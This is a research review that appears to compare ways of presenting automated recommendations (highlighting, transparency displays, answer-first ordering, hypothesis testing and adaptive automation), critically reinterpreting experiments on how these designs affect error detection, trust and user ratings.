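Users can only rate what they have experienced. In the original example, someone with the recommending aid catches an error in 1.2% of decisions on average. If errors are independent, about 30% of users will have caught none after 100 decisions (0.988¹⁰⁰). These users will have spent 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, more than they would have with the acting aid, without catching an error. If they rate the recommending aid lower, their rating accurately describes their experience.

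Users of the acting aid notice an error in only 0.4% of decisions. After 100 decisions, 67% of users will have noticed no errors, although there is an 87% chance that the system has made at least one. Unless someone tells these users about the errors they missed, they have no reason to lower their rating.

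## Changing how recommendations are given

In the break-even example, the recommending aid took 12 seconds per decision and its users caught 60% of errors. A designer can try to improve both figures, while still leaving the decision to the user, by making the aid's proposals easier to check, presenting them at a different moment, or asking the user for a different kind of response. The level of automation can also change during the work, so that the system does more when the user is busy.

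In most experiments on these changes, users answered questions about trust, workload or ease of use, but not about benefit. Many experiments also measured how often people accepted good advice separately from how often they rejected bad advice. The distinction matters because a change can improve acceptance and ratings without making people better at catching errors.

### Highlighting the problem as well as solving it

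A simpler aid that covers the same problem can make another aid's errors easier to notice. An air traffic control experiment published in 2025 tested this with 192 people. One aid highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would narrowly miss each other, but left participants to resolve the conflicts. The other resolved conflicts itself. Some participants had one aid and some had both, and the automation failed once.

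| Aids | What failed | People who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Acting aid | Acting aid | (baseline) |
| Both | Acting aid only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points more |

When only the acting aid failed, people who also had the highlighting detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with the acting aid alone. Griffiths and colleagues used a closely similar task that suggests why. Their acting aid told one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet as soon as the participant had accepted the second one into the sector, and their highlighting marked only pairs at the same altitude. If the combined aids worked this way, a pair that stayed highlighted was either a near miss or a conflict that the acting aid had failed to resolve, so people had few pairs to check.

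When the highlighting also failed, people did worse than with no highlighting. They had apparently stopped searching the rest of the display, which is an omission error from automation bias.

Whether the combination helps therefore depends on how often the two aids fail together. Let *q* be the share of the acting aid's failures in which the highlighting still works. Adding the highlighting changes the share of missed failures by

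−8*q* + 15(1 − *q*) = 15 − 23*q* percentage points.

This is an improvement only if *q* is above about 65%. Highlighting that works 95% of the time and fails independently of the acting aid would reduce misses by about 7 points. But if most of the acting aid's failures come from a lost radar track, the highlighting will usually miss the same aircraft. If *q* were 20%, misses would rise by about 10 points. So the highlighting's overall reliability is a poor guide to its value as a check.

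The aid that failed in the experiment took action rather than recommending it, so the experiment does not directly show what highlighting would add to recommendations. Highlighting would probably help when a recommending aid overlooks a conflict, because the controller would see a highlighted pair with no recommendation. It would help less when the recommended turn is wrong, because it marks the existing conflict, not the one the turn would create. The researchers inferred over-reliance from the missed failures, and their abstract gives no ratings of trust or benefit.

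### Showing how the aid reached its answer

An aid can also show the reasoning behind a recommendation and its predicted results, which researchers call transparency. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had 193 people choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and the importance of each criterion varied between missions. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as thunderstorms, changed its figures on these criteria. An aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B.

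All participants saw the aid's final score for each vehicle on each criterion. Half also saw which hazards the aid had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

| | Scores only | Scores and calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan and judged the aid's information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time per correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
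| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 64.8 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The calculation did not affect trust, which depended on the aid's reliability. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.1 among people whose aid was reliable on 90% of missions and 2.3 among those whose aid was reliable on 65%.

The calculation also did not help people reject wrong advice. With the more reliable aid, they rejected 67% of wrong recommendations when they saw only the scores and 65% when they also saw the calculation. This is probably because the display made the aid's reasoning easier to follow than to check. The aid often went wrong by leaving out a hazard, which users could notice only by comparing the display with the map and seeing that a symbol was missing.

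Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevents disuse of a less reliable aid. Among people who saw only the scores, those with the 65% aid did worse on the measure in the first row of the table than those with the 90% aid. Among people who saw the calculation, the difference was not significant. But this measure required people both to choose Plan A and to say correctly whether the aid's information was accurate, so someone who accepted a correct plan but overlooked a harmless mistake in the aid's figures failed. The 65% aid gave inaccurate information more often, and such mistakes are harder to see without the calculation. The worse result with the 65% aid may therefore partly reflect overlooked mistakes rather than rejected good advice.

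A later experiment with the same kind of task avoids this problem, because participants only had to accept or reject the plan. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students used two versions of an aid that was right 75% of the time. One version showed only how the aid had weighted the three criteria, and the other added its scores and calculations. With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster, and gave better ratings for workload, trust and usability. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they were more biased towards agreeing.

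This result is mixed for keeping a human check on the aid. Transparency made the aid faster and more pleasant to use, and people benefited more from its good advice. But a designer who looked only at overall accuracy and ratings could easily conclude that the human check had also improved.

About half of the students also saw a label with each recommendation that described the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60%. In principle, such labels are useful. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on her own, and the aid gives equal numbers of both kinds of recommendation. Without labels, she does best by accepting everything, and is right 75% of the time. With labels, she can accept the 90% recommendations, use her own judgement on the others, and be right 80% of the time.

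The students used the labels, rejecting more of the recommendations labelled "somewhat" confident and taking longer over them. But being more sceptical about doubtful advice helps only if users can tell which of it is wrong, and the students rejected more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones. Overall, they did no better than students without labels, and their ratings of trust and usability were no higher.

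### Answering before seeing the advice

If the user has to answer before the recommendation appears, the recommendation can't influence that first answer. This order loses most of the time an aid could save, but the designer hopes it will make the user's check more independent.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested this online with 300 people and analysed data from 298. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They read the records of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A scripted AI system also made a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. About half of each group also got an explanation that listed the three features of the record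 most in line with the prediction. Participants learned only at the end whether their answers were right.

People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction accepted more of its wrong predictions. Their estimated odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high, enough to raise an acceptance rate of 50% to about 61%. They also took longer to complete the study, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8, or about 10 seconds more per student if all the extra time went on the decisions. Their initial answers were right 67% of the time. Final accuracy across all participants was 73%, the same as the AI's, so on average the human check did not improve accuracy.

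Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a first answer were more open to the advice afterwards. But their measure counts every final answer that matched a wrong prediction, including those from people who had made the same mistake before seeing the prediction. Someone who commits to a wrong answer and then finds that the AI agrees has little reason to reconsider, whereas someone who sees the prediction and the record together from the start might look for reasons to doubt it. Answering first may therefore have made people more attached to their own errors rather than more dependent on the AI. The result is also based on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for everyone.

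Spillner and colleagues summarise earlier studies that were more favourable to having users answer first. Veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to do this, and in other experiments it improved performance or reduced over-reliance. Agreeing less often helps only if users are mostly right when they disagree, which is more likely with radiologists reading scans than with members of the public predicting the careers of students they have never met. Users' expertise may therefore explain part of the conflict between the findings, though the studies also differed in their tasks and in whether the comparison group got explanations.

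Reported trust followed a different pattern from behaviour, and the order of answering had no overall effect on it. Among people who got explanations, trust averaged 3.34 out of 5 for those who answered first and 3.09 for the rest. Without explanations, the averages were 3.20 and 3.25. The correlation between trust and how often people agreed with the AI was only 0.25, so differences in trust account for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Spillner and colleagues did not ask how much the AI had helped. Answering first might well lower people's ratings of that help, since people give advice less credit when it confirms what they already thought, as in Yang and colleagues' picture experiment.

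As a compromise, Spillner and colleagues mention asking users for a first answer only when the system has low confidence in its prediction. This would limit the extra time to cases where an independent judgement could add most, but users would also know, before forming a view, that the system's confidence was low.

### Testing several hypotheses

A recommendation with an explanation is an argument for one answer. Critics call this "recommend and defend" and propose that an aid should instead give the evidence for and against hypotheses that the user suggests, as a colleague might when asked about a possible diagnosis. In terms of levels of automation, this replaces a recommendation with a better analysis.

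de Vries, Franke and Schrills, in *Can Less Be More?*, compared the two arrangements with 11 physicians and 10 medical students. The cases were real forearm fractures in children. One system recommended a diagnosis and treatment and highlighted the factors behind them. The other let users test and compare several possibilities. Medical experts had scripted the output of both, with errors in a quarter of the cases. Each participant used both systems.

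The comparison matters for the strong claim because one aid makes recommendations and the other provides information. One of the questionnaires comes close to measuring rated benefit, because it asked whether the system's output helped people check their assumptions, justify their decisions and rule out wrong ones. But de Vries and colleagues tested only whether physicians and students responded differently to the change of system, not which system was better. They found no significant difference between the groups.

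In a rough test that pools the two groups' averages, ratings of how much the output helped differed between the systems by about 0.1 on a six-point scale, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a difference of more than half a point in either direction. Trust ratings were almost identical. Accuracy, accuracy on the misleading cases and confidence each differed by less than two standard errors. The text and the note to the table disagree about which system some of these differences favour, but the differences are too small for this to matter much.

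This is weak evidence against a large dip, from a very small sample. The researchers also did not measure how long it took to think of hypotheses and work through the feedback on each, and this extra time is the drawback most likely to annoy a busy physician. However, De Vries and colleagues cite work in which systems that gave recommendations made clinicians feel they were competing with the machine, so some stopped using it. A tool that answers questions might avoid that reaction even if it takes longer.

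### Choosing an answer or agreeing with one

Users can be asked to choose an answer, or to agree or disagree with the one an aid recommends. With only two options, these tasks are logically the same. In both vehicle experiments, Plan A was always the plan the aid recommended, so choosing a plan also meant agreeing or disagreeing with the aid.

With more options the two formats differ, because someone who rejects a recommendation still has to find something better. Suppose the controller can accept a turn with one keystroke but needs 15 seconds to work out another, which we assume would be right. If a wrong turn adds 100 seconds to her later work, rejecting the recommendation saves time on average only when the chance that it is wrong is above 15%. If the aid also listed a sound alternative that she could select in 3 seconds, she should switch to it whenever that chance exceeded 3%. The format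 therefore affects how much doubt a sensible user needs before overruling the aid.

A second option also takes time to read and compare. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment with the moving boxes, people eliminated fewer boxes when they had to consider the computer's options as well as their own, so a list of alternatives could take more time than it saves.

Gegoff and colleagues used a third format, in which participants stated whether the aid's information was accurate while choosing a plan. Participants still accepted about a third of the more reliable aid's wrong recommendations, although this format might be expected to make them look for mistakes. None of these experiments varied only the format, so its separate effects on performance, reliance and ratings remain unmeasured.

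### Changing the level during the work

A fixed level of automation suits some moments better than others. A controller may want to make every decision when handling three aircraft, but want the system to take over some decisions when handling fifteen. In adaptable automation, the user changes the level, whereas in adaptive automation the system changes it in response to the situation or to signs of the user's mental state.

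*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes an adaptive design with two levels of automation. At the higher level, the system accepts incoming aircraft and resolves predicted conflicts. If the controller's vigilance falls, the system returns these tasks to her. It then highlights any conflict predicted within 60 seconds and any aircraft that has flown 1.5 nautical miles since she last looked at it, which takes 12 seconds at 450 knots.

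The reasoning is that work keeps people alert. But this rule gives the controller more to do when she is paying least attention, and she has to take over traffic that the system has been managing. The highlighting is presumably meant to ease this transition. It also means that the lower and higher levels differ both in how much work they leave her and in how much they help with attention, so comparing them could not separate the two effects.

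It also matters whether the person has any say in the change. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied this with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators had to track a moving target, manage fuel, respond to warning lights and answer radio calls at the same time. A model estimated their workload from the combination of tasks under way. When estimated workload was too high, the system either turned a switch red to suggest that the pilot hand over a particular task, or took the task itself. When estimated workload was too low, the system either suggested returning a task to the pilot or returned one. Pilots could ignore the suggestions but could not prevent the imposed changes.

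Every pilot used both versions, each with and without a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a change. The table averages the results with and without the panel.

| | Suggested | Imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 |
| Score for radio calls (0 to 100) | 69 | 44 |
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.64 |
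| Perception of current readings (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The differences in the last three rows were statistically significant. They favour suggestions for radio calls and understanding, and imposed changes for perception. The results for radio calls and understanding need some caution. The system scored about 80 on any task it was running, so the higher score for radio calls may partly reflect how often pilots left that task to it. One of the questions about understanding was which tasks the system had recently taken over, and this is easier to remember for someone who operated the switches.

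Vogl and colleagues also conclude that pilots trusted the system more when it made suggestions. They base this mainly on eye movements, which showed that pilots spent less time looking at the fuel task while the system was running it. By the definitions used here, looking less is reliance, not trust. Looking less isn't obviously an improvement either, because a system that manages a task only about as well as a novice needs watching.

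Their advice to hide the explanatory panel during demanding work is harder to accept. They report that the panel impaired multitasking and the ability to anticipate events, but their own averages for both are better with it. Multitasking efficiency was 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it, and anticipation was 0.63 with it and 0.29 without. Only understanding was clearly lower with the panel, at 0.70 compared with 0.78. They had reversed the sign of the multitasking scores so that higher values meant more workload, which may have caused some of the confusion.

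The most useful results on how users rate recommendations showed no clear difference. Vogl and colleagues compared two versions of a system, using the same tasks and the same underlying model. One version recommended a change and left the pilot to make it, while the other made the change itself. Professional pilots gave the two almost the same ratings for trust and workload, although the recommendations gave them an extra decision to make on an already crowded display. Vogl and colleagues did not ask which version had helped more, and with 24 pilots they could have missed a moderate difference. They also did not test an intermediate version that announced each change and gave the pilot a few seconds to veto it, which would have spared pilots most of those decisions while leaving them in control.
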